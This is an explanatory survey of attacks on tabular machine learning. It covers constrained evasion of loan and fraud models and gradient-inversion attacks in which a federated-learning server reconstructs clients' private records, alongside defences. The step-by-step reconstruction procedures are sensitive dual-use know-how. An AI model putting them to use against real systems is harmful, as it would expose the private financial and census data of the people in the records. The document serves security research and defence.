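# Attacks on tabular machine learning in federated, online, streaming and continual settings

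## Tables, ways of learning from them, and what a threat model states

Tabular data is arranged in rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet or a database. A table might have one row for each loan applicant, patient or network connection, and one column for each thing known about them. Banks, hospitals and network operators train machine-learning models on such tables to score credit, diagnose illness and flag fraud or intrusions. Some people stand to gain from a wrong answer and may try to cause one. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how they could do this and how to stop them.

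Most of that research on tables assumes that an organisation trains a model once, on a table nobody has tampered with, and that an attacker then edits a single row to fool it. Many working systems operate differently. Banks train a fraud model jointly without pooling their customers' data. An intrusion detector updates as new connections arrive, and a malware classifier learns one family of malware after another. Some recent models take a set of labelled example rows as input when they make a prediction. In settings like these, an attacker may be able to change the model or read other people's training data.

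### A table of loan applicants

Suppose a lender keeps the following table (the figures are invented, with money in dollars).

| Applicant | Date of birth | Employment | Annual income | Loan amount | Monthly rate | Term in months | Monthly instalment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 Apr 1988 | Employed | 52,000 | 12,000 | 1.0% | 36 | 398.57 | Repaid |
| B | 3 Sep 1975 | Self-employed | 38,000 | 20,000 | 1.0% | 60 | 444.89 | Charged off |
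| C | 27 Jan 1999 | Unemployed | 14,000 | 5,000 | 1.5% | 36 | 180.76 | Charged off |
| D | 8 Jun 1991 | Employed | 31,000 | 10,000 | 1.0% | 36 | 332.14 | Unknown |

Each row is a record, and the columns from date of birth to instalment are features. Income is a numerical feature, while employment is categorical, meaning its values are names with no natural spacing between them. The outcome is the label the lender wants to predict. Either the borrower repaid, or the lender charged off the loan, meaning it gave up on the debt. The lender fits a model to the records whose labels it knows, then uses the model to score applicant D's risk of default. The lender rejects D if the score passes a threshold.

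*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) builds a full-sized version of this table from the public records of Lending Club, an American lender. The table has 47 features, about 915,000 training records and 305,000 test records, and a fifth of the loans ended in a charge-off. The paper's neural network ranked a random bad loan as riskier than a random good one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That performance is mediocre even without an attack, but it is normal for credit data.

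### Why numerical distance misleads

The standard definition of an attack on a trained model comes from image recognition. Given a classifier $f$ and an image $x$ of true class $y$, the attacker wants a changed image $x'$ such that

$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le \epsilon .$$

The second condition caps the distance between the two images. With $p = 2$ this is straight-line distance, and with $p = 0$ it is the number of entries that differ. The cap is a proxy for whether a person would notice the change. It works fairly well for images, because each entry is the brightness of a pixel, and a picture of a cat still looks like a cat after slight changes to many pixels.

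The columns of a table have no common meaning. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of the field, gives the example of an applicant whose employment status changes from employed to unemployed. Only one feature differs, so the $p = 0$ distance is 1, the same as if the applicant's income had risen by a dollar. Models take numbers as input, so engineers usually give each category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest. The straight-line distance between any two categories is then $\sqrt{2}$, whether the applicant goes from employed to self-employed or from employed to unemployed.

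Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, go further and argue that closeness is the wrong thing to measure. Their example is a fraud detector that looks at the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. Is a change from an Android phone to an iPhone imperceptible? The question has no clear answer, and a thief wouldn't care about it anyway. The thief cares what a second phone costs. They therefore replace distance with a cost function $c(x, x')$, which can be in dollars, can add up over features, and can make an increase dearer than a decrease. They also let attacks differ in value, since a fraudulent payment of 2,000 dollars is worth more than one of 200. If $g(x')$ is the gain from a successful attack, its utility is

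$$u(x') = g(x') - c(x, x'),$$

and the attacker proceeds only when $u(x')$ reaches some minimum margin.

A defender has to guess the attacker's costs. Kireev and colleagues answer that a lower bound is enough, because a system that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, keep distance because human staff check some decisions by hand and may catch a record that looks odd, so a small change is still useful to an attacker. That is a fair point, though one could also treat the risk of getting caught as a cost and subtract the expected loss from the attacker's gain. In the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 34 of the 53 studies build distance into the attack's objective.

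### Feasible and infeasible edits

Whatever the measure, an edited record must describe something that could exist. The rules it must obey to do so are called feasibility constraints, which Dyrmishi and colleagues sort into three groups. Mutability constraints specify which features an attacker cannot change, such as a date of birth. Structural constraints set each feature's type and valid range. For example, an age must be a whole number from 0 to 120, and an employment status must come from a fixed list. Dependencies tie features to each other, as when total debt must equal mortgage debt plus credit-card debt.

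Loan data contains a less obvious dependency. The instalment $I$ follows from the amount $L$, the monthly rate $R$ and the term $T$:

$$I = L \cdot \frac{R(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}.$$

Suppose the model rejects applicant D but would accept D with a lower instalment. D can ask for 60 months instead of 36, which lowers the instalment from 332.14 to 222.44. This edit is feasible if the lender offers the longer term at the same rate. Changing the instalment to 222.44 while leaving the term at 36 is infeasible because no such loan exists, and a one-line check would catch it. But the infeasible edit changes only the instalment, while the feasible edit changes both the instalment and the term, so the infeasible record is closer to the original under both distances above.

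Simonetto and colleagues in 2021 turned each such rule into a penalty that an algorithm can work with. The penalty is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows as the record departs from it. A rule $a \le b$ becomes $\max(0, a - b)$, and a rule $a = b$ becomes $|a - b|$. D's infeasible edit has a penalty of $|222.44 - 332.14| = 109.70$ before any rescaling of the features. For the Lending Club data, they listed 94 range limits, 19 features that only the lender controls, and 10 dependencies, 7 of them non-linear. For their botnet data, which records network traffic, they listed 360 dependencies.

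In the review, 19 studies enforce dependencies explicitly. In 14 of those, the researchers wrote the rules by hand from domain knowledge, and in the other five they extracted them automatically. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) also includes a procedure for learning constraints from data. If the list of rules is incomplete, an attack can be counted as successful even when it produces a record that a real lender would reject.

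Researchers disagree about whether a feasible edit that works is always an attack. If D takes the longer term, the monthly burden falls, and the model may be right to accept. Dyrmishi and colleagues hold that an adversarial example should keep its true class, as malware stays malware after its author disguises it. Kireev and colleagues drop this requirement and count a record as a threat if it is possible, within budget and gets the attacker what they want. The second view seems safer for fraud, where the attacker's success is the harm, but for credit it risks counting honest changes of plan as attacks.

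### The baseline: one finished model, one edited record

Evasion means changing an input so that an already trained model makes a wrong prediction. The usual method is projected gradient descent. Starting from the original record, the attacker computes the direction in which a small change most increases the model's error, takes a step in that direction, moves the result back within the permitted distance of the original if it has gone too far, and repeats.

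In 2021 Simonetto and colleagues tried this on 4,000 Lending Club records from the class that a lender would reject. The method fooled the neural network on 22.2% of them, but none of the altered records was feasible. Both that figure and the zero left after filtering out infeasible records greatly understated the network's vulnerability, because a genetic search fooled it with feasible records in 97.48% of cases. The search starts from many copies of the original record, mixes and mutates them, and keeps those that do best on the model's score, the distance from the original and the total penalty. Against a random forest, which averages many decision trees, it succeeded on 41.51% of records.

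The 2024 attack by Simonetto and colleagues combines the two approaches. It first runs a gradient method that includes the penalties in its objective and has a repair step to recompute any feature set by a formula, such as the instalment. It runs the slower genetic search only where the gradient method fails. The table below gives the accuracy of five neural networks on loans that a lender should reject, before and after the attack. It also gives the figures after adversarial training, a defence in which the developer trains the model on attacked records with their correct labels.

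| Model | Standard training, no attack | Standard training, attacked | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Adversarial training made TabTransformer and RLN much more robust but did little for VIME. It severely reduced the performance of STG and TabNet, even without an attack. This evidence suggests that adversarial training is worth trying on tabular data, but a developer has to check the result for each model.

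Constraints can also help the defender. In the 2021 experiments, the researchers added artificial yes-or-no features that each record whether exactly one of two existing features is at or above its average. An attacker who moves one of the two across its average must also update the artificial feature to match. The added features cut the genetic search's success rate from 97.48% to 80.43% on the loan network and from 100% to zero on the botnet network, even though the attacker knew about them.

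### What the 2025 review covered

The review by Dyrmishi and colleagues is the best overview of this baseline. They searched four academic databases in February and March 2025 for work on "tabular data" that also mentioned adversarial attacks or examples, and found 853 papers after removing duplicates. They kept 22 after screening and added 31 by following citations and searching manually, for a total of 53 studies with 61 distinct attacks. They excluded papers mainly about defences, papers that only reran known attacks, random perturbations, and attacks that act before the data takes tabular form.

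Of the 61 attacks, 58 target classification. Forty-four of the 53 studies consider feasibility in some form, but only 13 handle mutability, structure and dependencies together.

The review covers no attacks on training because it equates adversarial attacks with evasion. Papers about corrupting a training table therefore fall outside its scope, even though no rule excludes them. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that the field concentrates on models trained from scratch on single tasks. They describe the adversarial properties of newer techniques, such as prediction from example rows, as completely unexplored at the time.

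### The five parts of a threat model

A threat model is a set of assumptions about the attacker. Authors divide these assumptions differently. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy catalogue, the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2025 covers the stage of a system's life at which the attack happens and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For joint training, a threat model must also include the attacker's position. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues, 2022) separates insiders, who take part in the training, from outsiders, who for instance intercept messages, and divides insiders into clients and the server. Adding position to the other four gives five parts, which for the baseline are as follows.

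| Part | What it states | Baseline evasion of a loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Where the attacker stands in relation to the system | Outside the lender, as an ordinary applicant |
| Knowledge | What the attacker can see | Anything from the model's answers alone to its full parameters |
| Powers | What the attacker can change, and within what limits | The changeable features of one record, subject to the constraints and a budget |
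| Timing | When the attacker can act | After training and before the prediction |
| Goal | What the attacker wants | A wrong prediction for that record, such as an approval |

Within the baseline, attacks differ most in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's internals, a black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. The review counts 23 white-box attacks, 32 black-box and 6 grey-box. The strong results above are for a well-informed attacker. Simonetto and colleagues assume in both papers that the attacker knows every feasibility constraint, and the gradient methods also need the model's parameters.

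Attacks also differ in their timing and goal. Poisoning means changing the data or updates a model learns from in order to change the model. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial systems, separates poisoning of labels, feature values and whole added records from poisoning of the model updates that participants exchange in joint training. A backdoor is poisoning that makes the model give a chosen answer whenever a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. For example, a lender's model might behave normally except that it approves anyone who asks for exactly 7,777 dollars over 60 months. Ordinary accuracy tests would probably miss this because few test records contain the trigger. A reconstruction attack recovers private training records from what the training system reveals, without changing the model.

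### Learning across organisations

In federated learning, participants, called clients, train a model together by exchanging model updates, usually through a server, while keeping their own data. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term at Google for training on mobile phones. *Federated Machine Learning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) extended it to training across organisations and sorted the cases by how the table is split.

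In horizontal federated learning, the clients hold the same features for different people. The standard example is two banks in different regions, which have few customers in common but record much the same information about each customer. Each client ends up with the complete shared model.

McMahan and colleagues give two procedures for this case. Let client $k$ hold $n_k$ of the $n$ records in total, let $F_k(w)$ be the average error on its records of a model with parameters $w$, and let $\eta$ be the step size. In the simplest version every client takes part in every round. Under FedSGD, the server sends out the current parameters $w_t$, each client computes the gradient $g_k = \nabla F_k(w_t)$ and returns it, and the server takes one step:

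$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k .$$

Under FedAvg, each client does more work before it reports back. It sets $w^k = w_t$, splits its records into batches of size $B$, and for each batch $b$ updates

$$w^k \leftarrow w^k - \eta \nabla \ell(w^k; b),$$

where $\ell$ is the error on that batch. After $E$ passes through its data it returns its parameters, now written $w_{t+1}^k$, and the server averages them:

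$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k .$$

If one bank has 900 records and another has 100, their weights in the sum are 0.9 and 0.1. With batches of 30 and five passes, the larger bank takes 150 steps before it sends anything to the server. If each client makes a single pass with all its data in one batch, FedAvg is the same as FedSGD.

Under these formulas, a client sees the shared model and its own data. In the plain procedure, the server sees the shared model and each client's separate update, from which it may be able to reconstruct records. According to Yang and colleagues, designers of horizontal systems typically assume that clients are honest and that the server is honest-but-curious, which means it follows the protocol but tries to learn private data from what it receives. A client that sends false updates violates the assumption of honest clients, and the server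 can't inspect that client's data to check the updates.

In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different features for the same people. For example, a bank has its customers' credit history and a retailer has a record of what they buy. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Li, Thapa and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the more relevant arrangement in a number of practical cases. The party with the labels is called the active party, and the others are passive parties. Each party keeps the part of the model that handles its own features, so they must cooperate for every prediction as well as during training.

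### Learning from data that keeps arriving

Online learning means updating a model after each record or small batch. A fraud detector might adjust its parameters every time an investigator labels a transaction as fraudulent or legitimate. Anyone who can submit transactions then has some influence over training and can choose when to use it.

A stream is a sequence of records with no fixed end, and concept drift is a change over time in the distribution of the records or their labels. In a recession, for instance, incomes fall, and borrowers with the same income may also become more likely to default. Many systems run a drift detector, which signals such changes and often triggers retraining. This gives an attacker a reason to fake drift or hide it.

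Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks while trying to keep what it learned earlier. A lender might train a model on car loans, then mortgages, then business credit, with little or none of the earlier data still available. Later training can overwrite earlier skills, so performance on a task may drop long after training on it has ended.

In-context prediction requires no training on the user's table. Developers train a tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN, in advance for use on many different tables. The user then supplies a set of labelled rows, called the context, and the record to classify, and the model predicts without changing its weights. The lender could supply applicants A, B and C with their outcomes and request a prediction for D. An attacker who can alter one of those three rows may change the prediction for D without altering D's record or the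 model.

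## A server that reconstructs clients' records from their gradients

When banks train a model together under FedSGD, each bank sends the server a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the bank's average error would change with each parameter. The bank computes the gradient from its customers' records, which include details such as income, but doesn't send the records themselves. Because the server knows the model, it can search for records that would have produced the gradient it received, an attack called gradient inversion.

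An honest-but-curious server does no more than this searching. A malicious server also alters the parameters it sends out, so that the gradients that come back are easier to invert. (Organisations that hold different columns about the same people exchange other information, and can infer things from that instead.)

### Guessing records until the gradient fits

Researchers first demonstrated gradient inversion on images and text. Vero, Balunović and colleagues (2023), in *TabLeak*, built the first full attack for tables, with an honest-but-curious server as the attacker. Suppose a bank computes its gradient $g$ on a batch of 32 records. The server starts with 32 rows of random numbers, computes the gradient $g'$ that those rows would give, and measures the mismatch:

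$$\mathcal{E} = 1 - \frac{\langle g, g' \rangle}{\lVert g \rVert_2 \, \lVert g' \rVert_2}.$$

The mismatch is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. The server then adjusts the rows to reduce the mismatch, and repeats this 1,500 times. Before adjusting the rows, it estimates the labels from the gradient with an existing method.

Categorical features complicate the search. If an applicant is either employed, self-employed or unemployed, there is nothing halfway between two of the values for the search to step through. TabLeak gives each category a score $z_m$ that can be any number, and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

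$$\sigma(z)_m = \frac{e^{z_m}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

This function, the softmax, turns scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1 into shares of 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11. Small changes in the scores make small changes in the shares. At the end of the search, the server picks the category with the largest share.

The result also depends heavily on the random starting rows, so TabLeak runs the search 30 times and combines the results. The rows may come out in a different order each time, because a gradient averaged over a batch doesn't depend on the order of the rows. The server takes the run with the smallest mismatch as its reference and pairs the rows of every other run with the most similar rows in the reference. It then takes the median of each feature across the 30 versions of each row.

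How would the server know whether to believe the result? With a reconstructed photograph, a person can see whether it is a face or noise. A made-up loan applicant looks much like a real one. Vero and colleagues use agreement between the runs as a guide. For a categorical feature with $|D|$ possible values, where $p_m$ is the share of runs that ended on value $m$, they compute the normalised entropy

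$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\log |D|} \sum_m p_m \log p_m .$$

If all 30 runs give "employed", the entropy is 0. If 27 give "employed" and 3 give "self-employed", it is about 0.30, and an even split over all three categories gives 1. For numerical features, a similar formula uses the spread of the 30 values.

### What TabLeak recovered from census records

The main experiments use Adult, a table of 45,222 people from the US census with eight categorical and six numerical features. The model is an untrained neural network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. A reconstructed category counts as correct if it matches the true one, and a number if it is close enough, such as within 4.2 years for age or 3.8 hours for weekly working hours. The table below gives the percentage of features that the attack got right when the server already knew the labels. The random guesser ignores the gradient and draws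 each feature from its overall distribution in the data, which a real attacker would not usually know.

| Batch size | TabLeak | Without pooling the runs | Without the softmax | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95.2% | 92.5% | 91.3% | 53.9% |
| 16 | 89.9% | 85.3% | 79.0% | 55.1% |
| 32 | 79.3% | 74.3% | 70.8% | 58.0% |
| 64 | 73.4% | 68.9% | 67.3% | 59.0% |
| 128 | 71.4% | 67.4% | 65.2% | 61.2% |

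Having to estimate the labels lowered the server's accuracy to 86.7% at batch size 8 and 76.9% at 32, but made no difference at 128. A strong attack from image research, adapted to tables, reached 66.6% at batch size 32 with known labels and did slightly worse than guessing at 128.

Random guessing does well because people in the table resemble each other. Most have no capital gains, for instance. Out of 14 features per person, TabLeak gets about 11 right at batch size 32, and random guessing gets about 8. At batch size 128, TabLeak gets 10 right and random guessing gets between 8 and 9. The gradient therefore adds roughly one and a half correct features per person at that size, a much smaller leak than "71.4% of the data".

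The server can use the entropy to pick out the reconstructed values most likely to be correct, without seeing any true data. At batch size 128, 94.3% of categorical values in the lowest-entropy quarter were correct, against 62.8% in the highest-entropy quarter. For numerical values the figures were 93.5% and 42.2%. Some of the accuracy in the lowest-entropy quarter probably comes from features that are easy to guess anyway, such as country of birth, since about nine in ten people in the table were born in the United States.

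The server recovered numerical features less accurately than categorical ones, by up to 30 percentage points at the same batch size. Vero and colleagues suggest that this is because categorical features take up most of the encoded record, so getting them right does more to align the gradients. The correct category also only has to receive the largest share, while a reconstructed number has to fall within a narrow range. This is bad for privacy because many sensitive features, such as race or a medical test result, are categorical.

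The attack also works against FedAvg. The server simulates the client's local training on the rows it has guessed. With 32 records and known labels, TabLeak was 80.7% accurate when the client took one step and 73.7% accurate when it took 40 (ten passes of four batches each), compared with 57.7% for guessing.

TabLeak failed on linear models, getting 44.5% of features right at batch size 32, well below guessing. The small size of a linear model's gradient helps explain this. After encoding, 32 Adult records contain 3,360 unknown values. A linear model's gradient has at most a couple of hundred entries to match them against, so many different batches would fit it, while the neural network's has about 20,000. On a network with three layers of 400 neurons, TabLeak's accuracy rose to 89.6%. Choosing a small model is therefore a defence, but how much performance it sacrifices depends on the dataset.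 In separate tests of predictive performance, the linear model reached 84.7% on Adult, against 85.0% for the best neural network. On a dataset of German credit applicants, it reached 73.0%, against 80.9%.

The attack also weakens as training proceeds, with accuracy at batch size 32 falling from 79.1% in the first pass over the data to 64.5% in the fifteenth. But Vero and colleagues point out that the server can attack early. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) cautions that demonstrations of gradient inversion under controlled conditions may overstate the risk in real deployments. Not every simplifying assumption matters, though. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, found that an attacker who moderately overestimates the batch size generally does no worse, so keeping the batch size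 secret would be a weak defence.

### Why one neuron can give away a whole record

TabLeak's reconstructions are approximate. In some cases the server can instead compute a record exactly, with a single division.

Take one neuron in the first layer of the network. It multiplies the record $x$ by its weights $w$ and adds a bias $b$, giving $z = w \cdot x + b$. It then passes on $z$ if this is positive and 0 otherwise, a rule known as ReLU. Let $L$ be the model's error on the record, and let $\delta = \partial L / \partial z$, which we can call the record's error term at this neuron. If the neuron is active, meaning that $z > 0$, the chain rule gives

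$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \delta \, \frac{\partial z}{\partial w} = \delta x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \delta \, \frac{\partial z}{\partial b} = \delta .$$

The server receives both gradients because $w$ and $b$ are model parameters. If $\delta$ is not zero, the server can divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient to get $x$.

Suppose a record consists of scaled income, scaled loan amount and whether the applicant has a job. The first applicant's record is $(0.35, 0.80, 1)$, with error term $-0.2$, and the second's is $(0.60, 0.20, 0)$, with error term $0.1$. If only the first applicant is in the batch, the server receives a weight gradient of $(-0.07, -0.16, -0.2)$ and a bias gradient of $-0.2$. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives $(0.35, 0.80, 1)$, which is the exact record. If only the second applicant is in the batch, the server receives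 $(0.06, 0.02, 0)$ and $0.1$, and the same division gives $(0.60, 0.20, 0)$.

With both in the batch, and both activating the neuron, the contributions add up. (Training averages them, but the factor of one half cancels in the division.) The server now gets

$$\frac{-0.2 \, (0.35, 0.80, 1) + 0.1 \, (0.60, 0.20, 0)}{-0.2 + 0.1} = \frac{(-0.01, -0.14, -0.20)}{-0.1} = (0.1, 1.4, 2.0),$$

which matches neither applicant. Here the server could tell that something was wrong, because features scaled to lie between 0 and 1 can't be 1.4 or 2.0. But if both error terms had been positive, the result would have been a weighted average of the two applicants, with an ordinary-looking income and loan amount.

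The same division works on a linear model, where the error term is the gap between prediction and label. So although a linear model protects a batch of 32 records against TabLeak, it gives no protection to a client that sends the gradient of a single record.

### A server that chooses the model

The division works on a larger batch only for neurons that a single record activates. A malicious server can try to create such neurons because it sets the weights. A neuron responds to a record $x$ when $w \cdot x + b > 0$, which means the record lies on one side of a flat boundary, called a hyperplane, in the space of possible records. Earlier attacks set the weights so that most neurons would respond to very few records and some might respond to exactly one.

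Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025) showed in *Cutting Through Privacy* why this works poorly on tables. A hyperplane can separate one record from all the others only if that record is at a corner of the data's convex hull. With a single feature, only the largest and smallest values qualify, however many records there are. With $d$ features that follow independent normal distributions, the expected number of recoverable records among $n$ grows no faster than $(\log n)^{(d-1)/2}$. The share of records that such an attack can recover therefore approaches zero as the batch grows, and it falls faster when the table has fewer columns.

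The attack compares the boundaries of two neurons. If the server gives both neurons the same weights but slightly different biases, their boundaries are parallel, and their gradients differ only because of records in the slice between them. The server can search for slices that contain records and keep halving them until it has separated all the records. On HARUS, a table of smartphone motion measurements with 561 features, the attack recovered 99.98% of 4,096 records after 50 rounds, using a network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer. An earlier attack that looked for isolated records recovered 2.2%.

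The halving method can detect an empty slice, but it can't distinguish one record from several. It stops at a width that the attacker chooses in advance. If two records are closer together than that, the server gets a mixture of them without knowing it.

Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) fixed this in *No More Guessing* with an attack whose results the server can verify. In each round, the server proceeds as follows.

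1. It gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias. With 1,000 neurons, this makes 1,000 parallel hyperplanes.
2. It sets the later layers so that each neuron $i$ affects the model's output by a known constant factor $g_i$, whatever the record. One way is to make all later weights and biases positive, so that every later neuron is always active.
3. It collects the client's gradient and divides the part for each neuron by $g_i$, which puts all the neurons on the same scale.
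4. It subtracts the results for neighbouring neurons.

If $e_j$ is the derivative of record $j$'s error with respect to the model's output and $B$ is the number of records, the subtraction gives what Diana and colleagues call the slice vector:

$$s = \frac{1}{g_{i+1}} \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{i+1}} - \frac{1}{g_i} \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{slice}} e_j \, x_j .$$

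The contributions of records outside the slice cancel. The same subtraction on the bias gradients gives $\beta = \frac{1}{B}\sum e_j$ over the slice. If the slice contains a single record, $s/\beta$ is that record.

Suppose, for the two loan applicants, that the shared weights pick out income alone, and that one neuron responds to incomes above 0.5 and the next to incomes above 0.3. Only the second applicant activates the first neuron, which has a weight gradient of $(0.06, 0.02, 0)$ and a bias gradient of $0.1$. Both applicants activate the second neuron, which has gradients of $(-0.01, -0.14, -0.20)$ and $-0.1$, the same mixture that division could not separate earlier. Subtracting the first neuron's gradients from the second's leaves $(-0.07, -0.16, -0.20)$ and $-0.2$, and dividing the former by the latter gives $(0.35, 0.80, 1)$, the first applicant's record.

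To certify a slice, the server uses the next round. It draws new weights for the last layer, which changes every record's error term, and places new hyperplanes inside the slice. If the slice contains just one record, $x$, the old and new slice vectors are both multiples of $x$, and so of each other. If both applicants are in the slice and their error terms change from $-0.2$ and $0.1$ to $-0.1$ and $0.3$, the slice vector changes from $(-0.01, -0.14, -0.20)$ to $(0.145, -0.02, -0.10)$, which is not a multiple of the old vector. In general, the server checks whether the old vector is a linear combination of the vectors from the new, thinner slices. Diana and colleagues prove that if any of the thinner slices still contains two or more records, the check fails with probability 1.

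The proof assumes that the records in a slice are linearly independent, which is false if two rows are identical. The server would count the two rows as one person but would still recover their shared features correctly.

### 2,048 census records in 11 rounds

Diana and colleagues tested the 2026 attack on the California records in ACS Income, a table of US census data for predicting income. The attack recovered all 2,048 of the client's records in 11 rounds and certified them in the twelfth. The 2025 method needed 20 rounds, even with the ideal stopping width, which a real attacker wouldn't know. With a plausible width that was too large, it never recovered all the records, and about 8% of its output was mixtures.

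The older method is faster at the start. After four rounds it had recovered nearly 1,000 correct records, more than the new attack, but it had also produced about 430 false ones, with no way to distinguish them from the correct ones. The new attack produced no false records in this experiment. It also recovers the label, here the person's income, by finding the value that would produce the observed error term.

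These results assume that the network's first layer is fully connected and uses ReLU, and that the client sends gradients computed on its whole table at once. The client must also take part in a dozen rounds with the same records, each time loading the parameters it receives without inspecting them. The server needs to know only the range of each feature about the data, and it can't change the network's design. All calculations used double precision, a more exact number format than most training uses, but rounding errors still kept the attack from recovering every record in HARUS.

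The assumption that clients don't check the server's parameters seems the easiest for a client to remove. In the 2026 attack, every neuron in the first layer has identical weights, which would never happen in ordinary training and which a client could detect with one line of code. The 2025 method was even cruder, and in the 2026 experiments it ran with a bias of $10^{30}$ in the last layer. But such checks would miss a server that disguised its parameters better, and neither FedSGD nor FedAvg requires clients to run them.

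Local training makes the attack less exact because, with FedAvg, the hyperplanes shift while the client trains, so records no longer cancel perfectly. Diana and colleagues gave a client 1,024 records and the server 30 rounds. When the client made two passes in batches of 512, the attack recovered 863 records, along with 116 false ones. With five passes in batches of 128, it recovered about 259, with 27 false ones. The learning rate was very low, at 0.0001, which limits how much the hyperplanes shift. A server often sets the learning rate itself, so needing a low one may not be much of an obstacle.

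Recent work also needs fewer rounds and, for small batches, no tampering. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) start with records that are the only ones to activate some neuron. The server tries each possible label for a recovered record, computes the resulting gradient, and accepts the record if the figures match. It then subtracts the record's contribution from the whole gradient. This leaves only one record at some neurons that two had activated, so the server can recover that one too and repeat the process. From a single round of FedSGD on HARUS, an honest-but-curious server recovered all of a batch of 64 and 47.5% of a batch of 128. A server that adjusted the biases using a similar batch of outside data recovered everything in batches of up to 512.

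HARUS, the only table in those experiments, has 561 columns of sensor readings. In a loan table with a dozen columns, fewer records would stand alone at the start, and the process might stall early. Still, the result means that a client that sends gradients of small batches cannot rely on checking parameters alone.

### Hiding each client's update in a total

A more general defence is secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of all clients' updates. *DisAgg* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which each client adds a mask to its update and the masks cancel in the sum. Suppose two banks have gradient entries of $-0.2$ and $0.1$, and agree on a secret number, say 7. The first bank adds 7 and sends $6.8$, and the second subtracts 7 and sends $-6.9$. The server adds these to get $-0.1$, the correct total. Real systems first convert the updates to whole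 numbers and use random masks with wrap-around arithmetic, so that a masked value reveals nothing by itself. According to *DisAgg*, the conversion has a negligible effect on the model's accuracy.

With secure aggregation, the server sees only the total of the clients' gradients, so it has to separate mixed records, as it did with the two applicants in one batch. This should help a good deal against TabLeak, because the total acts like the gradient of a much larger batch. It helps less against the hyperplane methods, which are designed to separate mixed records. Diana and colleagues argued in 2025, without testing it, that with enough rounds their attack would still recover everyone's data, and that the server just wouldn't know which client each record came from. If they are right, hiding the client gives little protection for tabular data, because a birth date and a postcode can be enough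 to identify a person and probably their bank as well.

A malicious server can also try to defeat the masking by crafting a model for which only the targeted client's update is non-zero in certain positions, so that the total in those positions is that client's own update. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) counters this by revealing a position's total only if at least a set number of honest clients contributed to it. This would probably not stop the hyperplane attacks, which compare two totals that can each include many clients. The scheme also reveals to the server which positions are non-zero in each client's update. During a hyperplane attack, the server would learn from this whether a client has any records beyond a given boundary.

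### Noise and differential privacy

The remaining option is to make the gradients less exact. Vero and colleagues had clients add normally distributed noise to every entry of the gradient before sending it. The results below are for Adult at batch size 32, where random guessing gets 58.0% of features right.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Features TabLeak got right | Accuracy of the trained model |
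|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3% | 84.6% |
| 0.001 | 75.4% | 84.5% |
| 0.01 | 58.0% | 84.4% |
| 0.1 | 41.3% | 84.1% |

A moderate amount of noise made the attack no better than guessing and reduced the model's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. This encouraging result is the best direct evidence that a defence can work on tabular data. However, smaller batches needed more noise, and the test provides little evidence of how well noise would protect against future attacks or a server that tampers with the model.

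Differential privacy offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attack. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two tables $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

This $\delta$ is a small probability, unrelated to the error terms above. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, the output would have been almost as likely without any one person's record, so nobody can learn much about that person from it.

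Noise alone doesn't achieve this, because a single unusual record could change the gradient by more than the noise can hide. The standard method, DP-SGD, therefore also limits each record's influence. It computes a gradient $g_j$ for each record, shrinks any that are longer than a threshold $a$, and adds noise in proportion to $a$:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B} \left( \sum_{j=1}^{B} g_j \min\!\left(1, \frac{a}{\lVert g_j \rVert_2}\right) + \xi \right), \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, a^2 \sigma^2 I).$$

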